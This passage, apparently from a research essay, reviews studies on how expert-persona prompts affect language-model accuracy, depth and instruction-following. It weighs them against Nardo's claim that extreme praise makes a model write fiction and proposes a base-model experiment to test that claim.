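That dip looks a little like the fall that Nardo predicts, but fiction is an unlikely cause. Millions of people have graduate degrees, so mentioning one doesn't suggest an unreliable narrator. The gain from specialization also has a simpler explanation. Another model wrote those expert descriptions after seeing each question, so "an expert in groups and rings" also indicates which part of algebra to use.

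Irrelevant details often affected accuracy more than expertise did. Giving the model a name or a favorite color lowered accuracy by almost 30 points in the worst case. This measure uses only the worst result among twelve names or six colors, so it exaggerates the typical effect, but Luz de Araujo and colleagues also found a significant average drop. A researcher who compares one flattering sentence with no added sentence could easily mistake this kind of disturbance for an effect of praise.

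### Expert labels on open-ended work

Multiple-choice tests leave little room for the judgment people want from an expert. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open-ended questions in six fields, with and without expert roles. Another model scored the answers from 1 to 5 without being shown which prompt had produced them.

In the most elaborate version, a model picked the best of 38 expert roles for each question. The average score hardly changed, from 4.39 to 4.38, because depth of expertise rose from 3.64 to 3.92, about half a standard deviation, while clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55. Accuracy fell slightly, from 4.05 to 4.01. Roles made answers slightly better when the user wanted advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain, and made answers worse when the user wanted an explanation, such as how interest rates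 affect inflation.

Answers with these roles were also substantially longer and had more caveats and specialist terms. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the gain in depth comes largely from a change in style. They acknowledge that a model grading the answers may also wrongly score jargon as depth.

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined some of these problems in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*. They collected real requests in which users had assigned the model a role, removed the role from a copy of each, and gave both versions to eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A simulated user then continued each conversation for a few turns.

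With the role, expert depth rose by 18 to 20% of the scale in four Qwen models, 11% in Gemini 3 Flash and 8% in GPT-5.4. It barely changed in Llama 3.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The overall gain remained after the researchers adjusted for length, so longer answers can't be the whole explanation. Judges from three other model families also found the gain, but the judges disagreed on whether roles made the answers more correct.

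One example suggests that naming a role in a prompt can bring out knowledge the model would otherwise leave unused. A user wanted code to predict sepsis in patients with brain or spinal cord injuries. When the prompt included the words "as a data scientist", the model warned that the large amounts of fluid doctors normally give for sepsis can cause dangerous swelling in an injured brain. Ji and colleagues chose the example to illustrate the benefit, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

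The drawbacks were larger and more consistent. Every request came with rules that a program could check, such as using exactly eight sentences or ending with a fixed phrase. In every model, roles lowered the share of responses that followed all the rules by 17 to 30 percentage points. The odds of full compliance fell to about an eighth of what they were without a role, and adjusting for length made almost no difference. Compliance fell most for rules about the answer's content.

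A faithful imitation of an expert might do this too. Cardiologists normally use commas in clinical guidelines, so a model writing as one may be worse at obeying a ban on commas. But a careful cardiologist would notice the ban. If the model is imitating anyone here, it is imitating how experts usually write, without the attention a careful person would pay to this request.

Unsupported details, such as statistics with no source, became slightly more common in six of the eight models when given a role. This effect disappeared after adjusting for answer length, so roles seem to add such details mainly by making answers longer. Ji and colleagues sorted 321 of these failures from the largest Qwen model in its role, and found that a third were statistics and a quarter were names of people, organizations or the like. An inexperienced reader might take these details as signs of expertise.

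### How well the prediction fits

None of these studies found the fall that Nardo predicts, but their prompts were unlikely to produce it. The strongest praise in the prompts is an ordinary job title or a well-written professional profile, which would fit many real people. On Nardo's account, such labels belong on the rising part of the curve, where fiction is still unlikely.

Instruction tuning also changes how a model interprets a label. A base model treats "Jane is an expert" as evidence about who is writing and in what genre, while an instruction-tuned model treats "You are an expert" as a request it has been trained to follow. In effect, this later training gives the system prompt the authority of the outside-text that Nardo says a base model lacks. Hu and colleagues found that personas produced both larger gains and larger losses in models with more training to follow system prompts.

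Instruction-tuned models also have little room to improve, because developers have already trained them to answer as well as they can. One would expect little or no improvement on factual questions even if stated competence works on base models. The small or mixed effects therefore neither support nor refute Nardo's claim.

The losses also have other possible explanations. If labels change style without adding knowledge, answers should sound more expert while accuracy stays flat, which is roughly what Xiao and colleagues observed. If extra instructions interfere with recall, accuracy should fall as descriptions get longer, however plausible they are, and Hu and colleagues did find that longer ones did more damage. If the model is instead writing a fictional expert, a short absurd claim should do more harm than a long believable one. I think style explains most of the results on open-ended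 work, but not the drop on MMLU, where the model only has to choose an answer.

Nardo's argument also depends on fictional geniuses giving worse answers than real experts, and none of these studies measured that. Fictional characters usually answer simple factual questions correctly, such as what the capital of France is, because novelists look things up and a wrong answer would distract the reader. Jane's blueprints are a more serious concern, since a writer needs them only to sound right. Answer quality should therefore fall most on long technical work, which is also what a user would most want from an exceptional expert.

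### A test on a base model

A direct test would give a pretrained model the opening of an interview and vary only the sentence that introduces the guest. The guest could be a competent engineer, a respected specialist, one of the ten best in the world, the greatest engineer who ever lived, or someone with an IQ of 9000. All the introductions should be about the same length.

Researchers would score three things for each version:

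- accuracy, on both short factual questions and technical problems with answers that a program can check
- caution, on questions with missing information or no known answer, where a careful person would ask or decline
- the model's own estimate that the text is fiction

To make the estimate, they could again add an unfinished line about the text's origin, this time comparing endings like "a novel" and "an engineering magazine". They could also train a simple classifier to tell known novels from known interviews using the network's internal state, which could give a second estimate that doesn't depend on the wording of the added line. Andreas trained a small language model on documents by three types of invented author, and a similar classifier could identify the type with 98% accuracy.

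Extra versions of the prompt would separate the explanations. One could introduce an ordinary engineer who owns 9,000 grand pianos, an absurd detail unrelated to skill. If absurdity makes the model predict fiction, accuracy should fall here too. Another could present the genius openly as a character in a novel, to measure how well fictional experts answer. A third could add the promise that everything is true.

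Nardo's account predicts that accuracy will start to fall where the estimated chance of fiction rises, and that the promise won't prevent it. If accuracy falls while the estimate stays flat, something else is the cause. If the estimate rises and accuracy holds up, fictional experts are more accurate than people assume. The most worrying result for a user would be one like the toy table, in which the chance of fiction is already substantial when accuracy peaks, because tuning the prompt for accuracy would then select a prompt with a substantial chance of producing fiction.

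The experiment would need only about 1,500 questions per version to tell 60% accuracy from 55%, or fewer if every version gets the same questions. Running it on base models of several sizes would also show whether the peak moves with model size. Larger models should be better at detecting an unreliable narrator, so praise that improves a small model's answers might lead a large model to continue the text as fiction.
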